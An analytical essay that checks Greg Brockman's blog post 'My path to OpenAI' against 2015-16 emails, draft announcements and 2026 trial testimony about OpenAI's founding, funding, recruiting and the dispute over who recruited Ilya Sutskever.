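# Greg Brockman's "My path to OpenAI" and the record of OpenAI's founding

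## What Brockman's post says

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. In 2016 Greg Brockman, one of its founders, published a post on his personal blog, "My path to OpenAI", about how he came to help start it. Another founder, Elon Musk, later sued OpenAI, Brockman and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a jury in Oakland heard the case, Musk v. Altman, in April and May 2026. Witnesses testified under oath about who had done what in 2015, which made Brockman's short post more important than he could have expected.

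Brockman grew up in North Dakota and entered Harvard in 2008. He transferred to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then dropped out in 2010 to join Stripe, a young company whose software lets websites take card payments. He became Stripe's first chief technology officer (CTO) in 2013 and left in May 2015. He then became CTO of OpenAI, where he is now president. In 2015, Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests small sums in very young companies and coaches their founders. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, the scientist the founders most needed, worked at Google Brain, Google's group for deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks on data). He had helped build AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 led much of the field to adopt deep learning.

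The founders saw DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, as their rival. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) recounts Musk's side. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met once, and Musk decided it was worthless and began hosting his own dinners about the dangers of AI. Page also called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Musk later testified that this exchange was one of his reasons for wanting a counterweight to Google.

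### Where the post stands on the blog

The blog's front page lists "My path to OpenAI" directly above three entries from the months after Brockman left Stripe, and directly below a 2017 entry on his job at OpenAI. The earliest of the three is "Leaving Stripe". In the next, Brockman writes that he had long wanted to attend the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, if he ever had three months to spare, and that he now had them. The third is about his joining the board of Stellar, a non-profit that produces open-source software for digital currency. "My path to OpenAI" is therefore the first entry on that list published after OpenAI was founded.

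The Stellar entry shows that, months before anyone announced a non-profit AI lab, Brockman had already associated himself with a non-profit that gave its technology away, and had praised it for doing so. The idea of building OpenAI along similar lines would not have seemed strange to him.

It is a fairly safe inference that Brockman meant the post as recruitment, although he opens it with a story and no statement of purpose. His readers were programmers. An earlier entry on his work at Stripe has collected 3,553 "kudos", the blogging platform's version of likes. He was also practised at using public writing and talks to hire. His personal website lists a 2012 talk on recruiting at Stripe and an article on how the company thought about it. The new lab needed engineers as well as researchers, and in a later entry Brockman calls the equal value of the two a founding principle of OpenAI. In the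 same entry he admits that he made little progress towards becoming a machine-learning expert in the lab's first three years. A post by a programmer with no training in the field, about how he found his way into it, would have been directly relevant to other programmers who might do the same.

### Turing, the chatbot and programming languages

Brockman begins with the gap year between high school and college, when he started to program seriously. He had read Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" and was drawn to the idea of writing code that could understand something its author did not. He started building a chatbot ("how hard could it possibly be?") and got it to talk very convincingly about the weather, but he could get no further, and nobody seemed to have techniques that would make it really work. He set the project aside to build systems that could have a real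 impact, which he says he has done ever since.

At college he found a substitute in programming languages. A compiler translates the code a person writes into instructions a machine can run, and a static analyser looks for faults in a program without running it. Both have to work out facts about the program that the programmer may have missed. Brockman was thrilled that such a tool could "understand" (his quotation marks) a program in a way he couldn't, and then do something useful with what it found. Turing's paper had attracted him for the same reason, but in programming languages the methods already worked.

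Brockman gave a longer version of the Turing episode in 2026 to the technology newsletter Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Turing replaced the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test of whether a person can tell its conversation from a human being's. Turing's suggestion for passing the test stayed with Brockman. Since nobody could write down all the rules for answering questions, Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Programmers normally have to understand a solution before coding it, but this offered a way to tackle problems that no person knew how to solve. Brockman also said in the interview that he asked professors at Harvard whether he could do AI research. They showed him the language processing of the day, which was full of hand-built grammatical trees,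 and he concluded that this was not what Turing had been talking about.

The two versions fit together, but the later one has had a decade of deep learning to shape it. In the post's opening the lesson of the chatbot is that the techniques were missing. In 2026 the same year contains, in outline, the answer that OpenAI went on to pursue. Brockman may well have noticed the child machine at nineteen or twenty. Only the later telling gives it the leading part. (He also remembered the paper as some seventy pages long; it took up twenty-eight in the journal *Mind*.)

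Brockman has explained his start in programming in several ways. On his website, he says he spent much of his gap year writing a chemistry textbook until computers distracted him. In the Stratechery interview, he says the textbook led him to programming. A friend told him that no publisher would take a chemistry book from someone without a doctorate, so he learned to make web pages in order to publish it himself. His first program with real users was a competitive chatbot game, which drew 1,500 visitors in one day. In "Leaving Stripe", he says he got hooked because he loved making something from nothing, and soon wanted to build a start-up. These accounts are compatible, since a person can have many reasons for taking up programming. But "Leaving Stripe" opens by connecting his youth to start-ups, while the post, written at most about a year and a half later, opens by connecting it to AI.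 He chose episodes for the post that fit its subject, his path to OpenAI.

### Stripe

Brockman has explained his move from Harvard to MIT in much the same way each time. *The Longest Vacation* (2025), a biographical essay, quotes his blog, where he says he was trying to surround himself with people he could learn from and build something useful with. He told Stratechery about a Harvard computer club where two older students held technical debates that nobody else could follow. When they graduated, he was running the club and was supposed to hold the debates himself. He did not feel ready, and he went where he thought the better programmers were.

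Stripe's founders, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, found Brockman in a similar way. They were asking around at both universities for people who were good with computers, and his name kept coming up. He flew out to meet them in late 2010, and meeting Patrick convinced him to join.

Much of Brockman's job at Stripe was hiring, which matters for what followed. In *#define CTO*, an essay he wrote while still there, Brockman writes that he began by working on the servers and the vault that stored card numbers, then drifted into writing cultural guides, settling in new staff and running the recruiting programme. A colleague called this being a full-time "early employee". He describes going to great lengths to hire a head of engineering. All 25 engineers met to discuss the idea. The candidate, Marc Hedlund, then spent four days in back-to-back meetings, from ten to six, with everyone on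 the team. Brockman also called people who had worked with Hedlund, including some Hedlund had not named as references, and asked Hedlund how the two of them would settle disagreements.

After Hedlund took over management, Brockman asked about twenty CTOs and heads of engineering at other companies what they did all day, and decided he wanted to write code again. The essay is about management, so the fact that it doesn't mention AI proves little. It does show that Brockman had worked out how to stay at Stripe shortly before he left.

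### The return to AI and the talk with Altman

Brockman told Stratechery that his interest in AI revived in the early 2010s, when he kept seeing headlines about "deep learning" for one task after another on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. He had no idea what the term meant, so he asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions. He kept being introduced to his smartest college friends, which he took as a strong signal. He also ran a weekly reading group at Stripe on AI safety and the technology's long-term future, a subject he said was closer to philosophy at the time.

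By 2015 Brockman felt that Stripe would do well with or without him, and he chose to start a company rather than become a manager. Patrick Collison suggested that he first talk to Altman, who had advised many young people in the same position. Collison had introduced the two a couple of years earlier. About three minutes into the meeting, Altman had concluded that Brockman was leaving and asked what he would do next. Brockman said he was thinking of something in AI, and Altman said he was too.

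Brockman witnessed that exchange firsthand, though the three minutes may be inexact. His claim that Collison was hoping Altman would persuade Brockman to stay is less certain, because it is his interpretation of Collison's motive and only Collison could confirm it. His statement that Altman proposed the non-profit form is more reliable than the claim about Collison but less reliable than the account of the exchange, since he could have heard Altman propose it without knowing who thought of it first.

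### The dinner, the recruiting and the Napa outing

The plan for a laboratory took shape at a dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park in the summer of 2015. In his 2017 entry, Brockman dates the dinner to August and lists the guests as Musk, Altman, Sutskever, himself and "a handful of others". He writes that everyone brought their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had a clear vision of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. Brockman wanted to contribute however he could, and he and Altman began to gather a team.

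Brockman, who had run hiring at Stripe, took on hiring for a lab in a field he barely knew. That autumn he invited the researchers he most wanted to spend a day in the Napa wine country. OpenAI was announced in December, with Sutskever as research director and Brockman as CTO. Besides Altman and Musk, *The Longest Vacation* lists seven more people in the founding team: Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy, Pamela Vagata, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung and Trevor Blackwell.

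Brockman described OpenAI's origins in two interviews when the lab was new. In Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, he traced it to "a bunch of conversations" among himself, Musk, Altman and others interested in AI, with no single founding evening. He said it had started to turn from theory into reality only "this past January", apparently January 2016, and that the months since had gone into finding the right structure and people. He named Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that did much to create the modern personal computer, as an inspiration. In April 2016, Forbes's *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI* (High, 2016) reported that he counted the PARC scientist Alan Kay among his influences and hoped to foster a comparable place. The comparison was shrewd for someone trying to hire researchers, since PARC is known for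 its scientists' inventions far more than for what Xerox earned from them.

### Claims that other evidence can test

Brockman is essentially the only witness to the events in the post's opening paragraphs. E-mails from 2015 won't show, for example, whether the chatbot he wrote as a teenager could discuss the weather. His statements about the founding are easier to check, because other people were present and some of them kept records.

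| Brockman's claim | Where he makes it | Who or what could bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Collison sent him to Altman, and both men already had AI in mind | Stratechery | Collison, Altman |
| Altman proposed the non-profit form | Stratechery | Altman, Musk, letters from 2015 |
| The dinner took place in August 2015 | Brockman's 2017 entry | Invitations, the other guests |
| He and Altman gathered the team | Brockman's 2017 entry | The recruits, Musk, job offers |
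| The lab became real only in January | Business Insider | Drafts and offers from late 2015 |

Two accounts of Stripe's growth during Brockman's time there differ slightly, though the difference is unimportant. Brockman says the company grew from 4 to 250 employees, while *The Longest Vacation* gives 5 to 205.

Accounts differ on who persuaded Sutskever to join OpenAI. *The Longest Vacation* credits Brockman and Altman, while R&D World credits Musk, who called Sutskever the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. Brockman writes in his 2017 entry that the team still lacked a technical visionary after the dinner. Sutskever had attended, so by Brockman's account he had not yet agreed to join, and someone had to persuade him in the months that followed.

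## What the e-mails and drafts of 2015 and 2016 show

Most of the founders' 2015 correspondence that is now public was released because Musk sued. In March 2024, a few days after his first suit, OpenAI (2024) published several of his e-mails and announced that it would ask the court to dismiss his claims. Musk's case made others public, including a plan for the lab that Altman had sent him in June 2015, which is the subject of The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) released a second batch, arranged as a timeline, to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company in 2017. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the 2024 releases in date order. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises the trial exhibits made public up to 1 May 2026.

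Each side chose what to release. For example, Musk's lawyers quoted a line from Brockman's private diary in a court filing, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* printed the surrounding notes in response. The absence of an e-mail is therefore weak evidence that nobody wrote one. The released e-mails are good evidence of what their writers wanted at the time, since none of them was writing for a trial in 2015.

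### The plan before the dinner

On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought they could get many of the top fifty or so people. The technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", and if the project worked, the staff would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

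This strongly supports two of Brockman's claims. He says that Altman was already thinking of something in AI when they talked about Brockman's leaving Stripe, and Brockman left that same month. He also says that Altman proposed the non-profit form, and Altman proposes it here, about three months before the August date that Brockman gives for the dinner. The idea therefore predates the dinner, though somebody may have suggested it to Altman first.

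On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, and where it wasn't obvious how to use it properly, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in YC's start-ups, so that their gains would not depend on what they built. Altman also wanted Musk to visit about once a month, or at least support the lab in public, because it would help with recruiting. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

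Musk and Altman had therefore already agreed in writing on the clear vision that Brockman saw in them at the dinner. Neither e-mail mentions Brockman, and in June the plan had nobody to carry it out. Altman wrote only that "at some point" they would find someone to run the team, and that this person probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. Brockman joined a plan that was already some months old, and he doesn't claim otherwise. But a reader who starts with his account of the dinner will credit the guests with more of the design than they contributed.

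### The missing months

The compilation has nothing between 24 June and 20 November, a gap of 149 days. The dinner, the Napa outing and most of the recruiting took place during that gap.

The trial exhibits include an October message from Altman to Musk about money. According to The Verge, Altman suggested a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked him for another $30 million over five years. It seems more likely that $100 million was the target for all donors together and $30 million was Musk's share, because OpenAI has since said that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million in total. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" and doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give, since Facebook had its own AI lab.

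In the same e-mail Altman proposed a "Safety Board", starting with himself and Musk, whose approval would be a required "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went "in the wrong direction". So four months after "Agree on all", in the middle of recruiting, Musk, the largest prospective donor, still regarded control as an open question.

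A fundraising e-mail from Brockman to Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, probably dates from the same autumn. The Verge's live update *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* describes the e-mail, which lawyers showed him when he testified. Brockman named Musk, Jessica Livingston of YC, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the investor Peter Thiel as donors, and wrote, "I'm personally donating $100,000." He did not end up giving that sum, though he may well have meant to when he wrote the e-mail. But he was using his own gift to persuade Mayer to give, and the launch announcement, which he co-wrote, also lists "Greg" among the people who "are donating".

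The exhibits that The Verge had listed by 1 May include no invitation to the dinner, guest list or note written the morning after. Their absence need not be suspicious, since people who meet over dinner don't have to write to each other about it, and lawyers arguing over promises made to Musk had little use for letters to prospective researchers. But accounts of the best-known episode in OpenAI's founding therefore rely on the memories of those who were there, along with e-mails from before and after the dinner.

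### From YC AI to OpenAI

The compiled e-mails resume on 20 November, when Altman told Musk that the lab, provisionally named YC AI, would be a non-profit registered in Delaware. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, which turned the "second key" of October into a veto. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

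Musk objected to the structure, though not to the veto, for two reasons. He thought the lab should be independent of YC but have its support, and Altman's version sounded to him like a subsidiary. He also thought that paying people a salary from a charity plus YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". Altman had argued the opposite in June, that stock unconnected to the research would reduce conflicts of interest, and Musk had agreed. Musk now thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is the ordinary form of American for-profit company.

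OpenAI put that sentence at the head of its December 2024 timeline, under the statement that Musk had questioned the non-profit. But in another e-mail from that month, after what he called a "great call with Greg", Musk suggested to Altman an "independent, pure play 501c3", the tax-code term for an American charity. Any surplus would go into the lab's reserves. Brockman thanked Musk for a call on 22 November, so Musk probably wrote this within a few days of suggesting the C corp. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that Musk's side submitted e-mails from this November correspondence as evidence. Musk was changing his mind in November 2015, so reading only one side's selection would give a firm but wrong idea of what he wanted.

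After the call on 22 November, Brockman sent Musk a link to an early draft of the announcement. He wanted the lab to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to shift the conversation towards humanity winning, and he thought the text's most important job was to appeal to researchers. Musk wanted it to say less about YC and appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits. By 8 December, Musk had come to share Brockman's view without realising it. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman. "Not sure Greg totally gets that."

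The name changed over the same weeks. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces an exchange from the trial record. In it, Brockman suggested "Axon", "AI Summer" and "Difference Engine" to Musk. Musk thought Axon sounded like Exxon and leaned towards "Freemind", which he had described to Altman as the opposite of DeepMind's approach. He said he would support Brockman's next idea, "Cogito". On 3 December Musk wrote that they could call it the "Open AI Institute".

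The draft survives as YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, and comparing it with what OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December shows roughly how much changed in under three weeks.

| | Draft | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | First group in YC Research | Non-profit research company |
| Money committed | More than $100 million | $1 billion |
| Musk and Altman | Advisers | Co-chairs |
| Founding staff | Ten, including Keith Adams | Nine, without Adams |
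| Other advisers | Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay | Bengio, Kay, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine, Vishal Sikka |
| Long-term goal | "To build beneficial AGI" | A good outcome when "human-level AI" comes within reach |
| Sharing the work | Freely, at the researchers' discretion, "with an exception for safety" | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish; any patents shared |

The exhibits explain Musk's promotion from adviser to co-chair. In the e-mail about the charity, Musk told Altman that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", though it would shock many people. The compiled e-mails from those weeks don't mention Adams, and it is unclear why he dropped out. Nine people stayed, which was within the range of seven to ten that Altman had proposed in June.

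The announcement left the safety exception out of the passage on sharing and did not mention a board veto. At least one version released that day kept some of the caution. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, Conn (2015) reproduced the press release in *OpenAI Announced*. In that version, OpenAI wants AI spread as widely and evenly "as is possible safely". The phrase on OpenAI's own page is now "as possible". Either OpenAI edited its page later or it issued two versions.

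These documents also show that OpenAI started before January 2016, the date Brockman gave Business Insider for when the lab became real. He was already sending official offer letters on 22 November 2015, and OpenAI filed its articles of incorporation on 8 December. He may have been thinking of when people started work.

### Pay and the launch-day counteroffers

The offer letter that Brockman showed Musk carried a salary of $175,000. A second letter promised 0.25% of each YC batch (the start-ups YC funds at one time) that the recruit was present for. To justify the stock, YC would make the researchers advisers or, in the words of The Verge (2024), "part-time" partners. Brockman described these as the first official offers and apologised to recruits in advance for any "bumpiness". This is solid support for his claim that he and Altman gathered the team, at least for the last stage, because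 he sent recruits their offers himself, with a list of benefits and an invitation to come to him with questions.

On 8 December, Musk and Altman both warned in their drafts of the opening paragraphs that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published text describes the work as "difficult" but does not mention pay.

At 11:30 on the morning of 11 December, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone in OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the lab. He said DeepMind's people had been cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, and asked whether he could raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. Musk first asked, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He then offered to telephone anyone who was wavering. At 12:15 Altman answered, "yes committed committed. just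 gave his word." OpenAI's announcement was due at 1:30.

Sutskever therefore gave his final word little more than an hour before the announcement that named him research director, if all those times are Pacific. Three weeks earlier, Altman had listed him for the board, and Brockman had already named him research director in the draft and was discussing names with him. He had been acting like a founder before he finally agreed to be one. That fits Brockman's recollection that the team still had no technical visionary after the dinner. An early conversation plainly did not settle the matter, so anyone who claims to have recruited Sutskever has to explain the whole period from August to lunchtime on 11 December.

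The rise went through the next day. On 21 February 2016, Brockman e-mailed Musk that the founding team had received an extra $100,000 each, which took the standard salary to $275,000. In return, he and Altman had asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. New recruits would get $175,000 plus a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in YC or SpaceX. Musk had asked for a similar arrangement in November, with cash as the default and stock as an option.

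Brockman also worked out what the stock was worth. Nobody could sell it for about eight years, so he discounted it by 20% for each year of waiting. That leaves about 17% of the original value, so $750,000 at the end is worth about $125,000 now. He set the $125,000 equal to 0.12% of YC stock. If the founders' 0.25% was in the same units, it came to roughly $260,000 a year, about twice the cash bonus for which they could permanently swap it, so on his figures the swap would have been unwise. Brockman did not know whether anyone had taken it.

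He then listed what others were paying:

- Facebook's AI lab had made Zaremba a spoken offer of about $1.25 million a year.
- Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock.
- Ian Goodfellow, a Google Brain scientist whom Brockman badly wanted, had $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.
- Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, and Brockman thought nobody good was accepting.
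- DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000, and Schulman thought he could get $300,000.

Zaremba's new salary was thus less than a quarter of what he could have had, so he did make the sacrifice mentioned in the announcement's early drafts. Schulman made almost none after the pay rise. The one DeepMind figure on the list is far from "massive", though it may date from before the launch.

Brockman was strikingly unsure in the February e-mail. He wrote that he did not yet feel comfortable making these decisions on his own, and he asked whether to hold firm if Tulloch tried to negotiate. He even worried that the interns' pay of $9,000 a month had lost the lab a candidate. Musk replied, "Let's go higher." He wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that Deepmind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Brockman and Altman did build the team,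 as the summary version of the founding has it, but the e-mails show that they went to Musk for permission on money and that he told them to spend more.

### The billion dollars

The announcement's best-known figure, $1 billion, also came from Musk. After reading the draft, he told Brockman that they needed a figure much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed saying they were starting with a $1 billion commitment, and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

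The backers barely changed between the November and December texts. Both list Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, Livingston, Thiel and Infosys, while Amazon became Amazon Web Services and Y Combinator became YC Research. The total stated for these nine backers rose from more than $100 million to $1 billion, and Musk's promise to Brockman is the only explanation in the correspondence. The announcement said that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. On launch day, Fortune (2015) described the sum as "the $1 billion donated".

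Four days after Brockman's e-mail about pay, according to the date in The Tech Emails Files, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. The lab had become more expensive than he had budgeted for because of salaries in the field and the speed at which Musk wanted to grow. The Verge reports that Musk agreed, and that another $10 million a year would come from Altman and $5 million from other donors. That makes $35 million a year, or $105 million over three years. This total was roughly the sum in Brockman's draft, though the founders had announced a billion dollars eleven weeks earlier.

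Even that took time to arrive, as the list of Musk's contributions shown at the trial starts in May 2016. OpenAI says the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk said in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but told the jury $38 million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes OpenAI's lawyer asking him whether he had ever contributed $1 billion.

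An ordinary reader would take the sentence to mean that nine backers had pledged a billion dollars, but the figure depended on Musk's promise to make up any shortfall. Brockman had received that promise himself, so he knew this when he put his name to the announcement. One can still defend the word "committed", because Musk was rich enough to pay, he had put the promise in writing, and nobody asked for the whole amount.

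### "Open", in private and in public

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders a complaint about their interviews. The sender argued that open-sourcing AI (publishing it for anyone to use) would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to a blog post that argued this at length. The sender's name is blacked out in the 2024 releases, but The Verge identifies him from the trial exhibit as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

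Sutskever replied within the hour that the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities increase very suddenly. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great many computers to build the unsafe kind. So as the lab got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". The "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

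OpenAI quoted this exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away, and the e-mail is strong evidence for that. But the body of OpenAI's post ended the quotation just before the words in brackets, with a note leading to the e-mail. The omitted words affect how to read what the founders published in 2016, because in them Sutskever told Brockman and the other recipients that openness was, at that stage, partly a way to attract staff.

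On 21 March a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Before answering, he sent his draft replies to Musk to make sure they were "aligned" with what Musk would say. He wrote that giving research away seemed the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that the benefits would go to the world in any case. Asked about putting AI in as many hands as possible, he wrote that many agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check, though he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

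The reply contains nothing false, and it is franker than the launch announcement, which had not warned that the sharing might stop. But it gives benefit to the world as the reason for openness and leaves out recruitment, a reason Brockman had seen Sutskever give eleven weeks before. Musk wrote back "Sounds good" six hours later. Companies often clear statements with their chairmen.

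## What the founders said later, in interviews and under oath

### The date and the guests

Brockman's 2017 entry is still the main source for the date of the dinner. In August 2015, he writes, OpenAI was "just an idea articulated over a dinner". He gives the month from memory, but the e-mails and trial exhibits make any other month unlikely. On 24 June Altman had nobody to run the team, and by October, according to a message in the exhibits, he was already asking Musk for money. A first conversation among the founders, followed by weeks of recruiting, fits most naturally in August, between those dates.

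The "handful of others" who joined the four founders Brockman names are harder to identify. Musk hosted other dinners about the dangers of AI, so a guest who remembers discussing them with him at dinner may be thinking of a different evening.

### Napa, and a plan that lasted ten years

Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, described the Napa outing in *What could make AI conscious?*, an interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent, after OpenAI had built its language model GPT-3 and before Musk sued. He said he first heard about the lab from Brockman in New York, and that he told Brockman that Sutskever was one of the most important people to recruit. He dated the outing to "around November 2015" and said he met Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy there.

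The Napa trip could have taken place in November, but only in the first three weeks. Brockman was sending out official offers by November 22, and the draft announcement he showed Musk that day already listed the founding staff. Everyone Zaremba remembers meeting went on to found OpenAI, but he may easily have left out anyone who came to Napa and then turned the job down.

Zaremba says the group discussed the steps to AGI and what was still missing. At the table, Altman asked everyone for a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe. Their answers were sophisticated, and Zaremba decided he would like to work with them. He also recalls that researchers at the time considered anyone who talked about AI safety "pretty much crazy". That helps explain why a day with people who took such questions seriously could compete with Facebook's far higher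 offer to him.

According to the show notes for The Knowledge Project's *Greg Brockman*, a later interview with Shane Parrish, the Napa outing produced the three-step technical plan that OpenAI has followed for a decade. Zaremba also remembers a discussion of steps, but he told Gradient Dissent that OpenAI began with "all sorts of projects" and without being clear about exactly what it wanted to build. He led its robotics team, which expected to go very far with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on data that the system generated for itself. He eventually disbanded the team after concluding that first training a model on large amounts of existing data was far cheaper.

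Brockman gave a less orderly history to John Collison, the Stripe co-founder, on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025. Some people think OpenAI set out to prove that more computing power would produce better AI, he said, but "it was almost the other way around". The staff noticed the effect while training a program to play the video game Dota 2. They began with 16 processor cores and kept doubling the number, and each time the program's performance roughly doubled too. He added that they had pursued the technology with no idea how anyone would use it.

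The founders may have agreed at Napa on which problems to solve, and in what order, and still been surprised by what solved them. The plan is much less likely to have determined what OpenAI did for ten years, given the projects OpenAI tried and dropped. Successful people tend to remember their early ideas that worked better than the ones that didn't.

A smaller detail from 2026 is more likely to be accurate. Brockman told Stratechery that in November 2015, "before it even really started", the founders already imagined an AI that would look at the pixels on a screen and operate a keyboard and mouse, and so could do any task a person does on a computer. He was about to release a model with that ability, which gave him a reason to say the idea went back a long way. Still, the month matches Zaremba's date for Napa, and the interviewer immediately connected the idea with OpenAI's early work on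 video games.

Repetition in these interviews adds less support than it seems to. Brockman told Collison and Stratechery the same well-practised story about how he discovered deep learning, including the detail about his smartest college friends, but both accounts come from him. Collison also accidentally tested Brockman's memory by reminding him that in 2017, on the way to a Y Combinator event, he had predicted AGI in two or three years. Brockman asked, "Did I say that?" Collison was sure he had, and Brockman replied, "I don't see the recording."

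### Musk's account

Musk took the stand on 28 April 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026) and testified for more than seven hours over three days. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that he "came up with the idea, the name", "recruited the key people", taught them everything he knew, and "provided all of the initial funding".

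Musk's strongest claim is to the name, since he suggested "Open AI Institute" in writing. But the earliest proposal for the lab in the released correspondence is Altman's, dated 25 May. Although the two men may well have discussed it earlier, nothing Musk wrote at the time shows him proposing the lab first.

The claim that Musk provided "all of the initial funding" is too strong. Under the budget that he and Altman agreed on in February 2016, Musk was to give $20 million of the $35 million needed each year, or 57%. Sources also differ on when he started giving. PBS (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, dates his contributions of about $38 million from December 2015, but the list that lawyers showed the jury starts in May 2016. If the list is complete, somebody else paid for the first months.

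Musk also told the court that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and "specifically chose not to", because he meant it to be a charity. Aaj News points out that the 2015 announcement does not use the word "charity". That is a weak objection, since the announcement describes a non-profit and Musk had privately asked for a 501c3 charity. His e-mail of 20 November fits his testimony less well, because in it he preferred an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside. He did choose the charity in the end, but Altman had proposed a non-profit six months earlier.

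### Who recruited Sutskever

Musk testified that he had poached Sutskever from Google. The Decoder quotes him as saying that Larry Page afterward "refused to speak to me ever again".

Brockman gave his version on 4 May. Local News Matters reports that he put himself in the middle of the effort. Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then "waver", and the two of them talked several times. As the announcement approached, Brockman pressed him for a decision and got a yes in a last-minute text message. (The same report has Sutskever working at DeepMind. He was at Google Brain, and the slip is a reminder that most people know this testimony only through reporters' notes.)

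The launch-day e-mails fit Brockman's account closely. Musk asked that morning whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes", which suggests that Sutskever had already given a less firm one. Musk had to ask, so he was not handling the final stage. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word, but did not make clear to whom. Altman may have heard it from Sutskever himself or been passing on what Brockman had just told him.

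Brockman's testimony fits the documents well, but that is less impressive than it would have been ten years ago. OpenAI and Musk's lawyers had made much of the 2015 correspondence public well before the trial, and any competent lawyer would have taken Brockman through it before he testified. A witness who knows what the documents contain will rarely contradict them. The text message would be better evidence than his description of it. His 2017 entry also supports his account, because he wrote in it, long before the lawsuit, that after the dinner the team still lacked a technical visionary.

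None of this disproves Musk's claim about the earlier months. Very few of the released e-mails date from between late June and late November, and the October exchange between Altman and Musk was about money and control. Musk could have spent hours on the phone with Sutskever in that period. He was willing to make such calls, since he offered on launch day to call anyone who was having doubts. If Musk describes Page's anger correctly, Page blamed him. But Page would have had good reason to blame a famous friend whose name was on the project, no matter who had persuaded Sutskever.

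Zaremba's account is weak evidence against Musk's claim to have recruited Sutskever. Zaremba said he discussed Sutskever with Brockman, and he did not list Musk among the people he met at Napa. He was an OpenAI employee when he gave the interview, but no court case then depended on the answer. Most probably, Brockman and Altman asked Sutskever to join, and Musk's money and reputation were a large part of what they had to offer. If so, Musk's statement "I recruited Ilya" is an exaggeration with some truth in it. Brockman's story is also incomplete if it suggests that his text message was what persuaded Sutskever.

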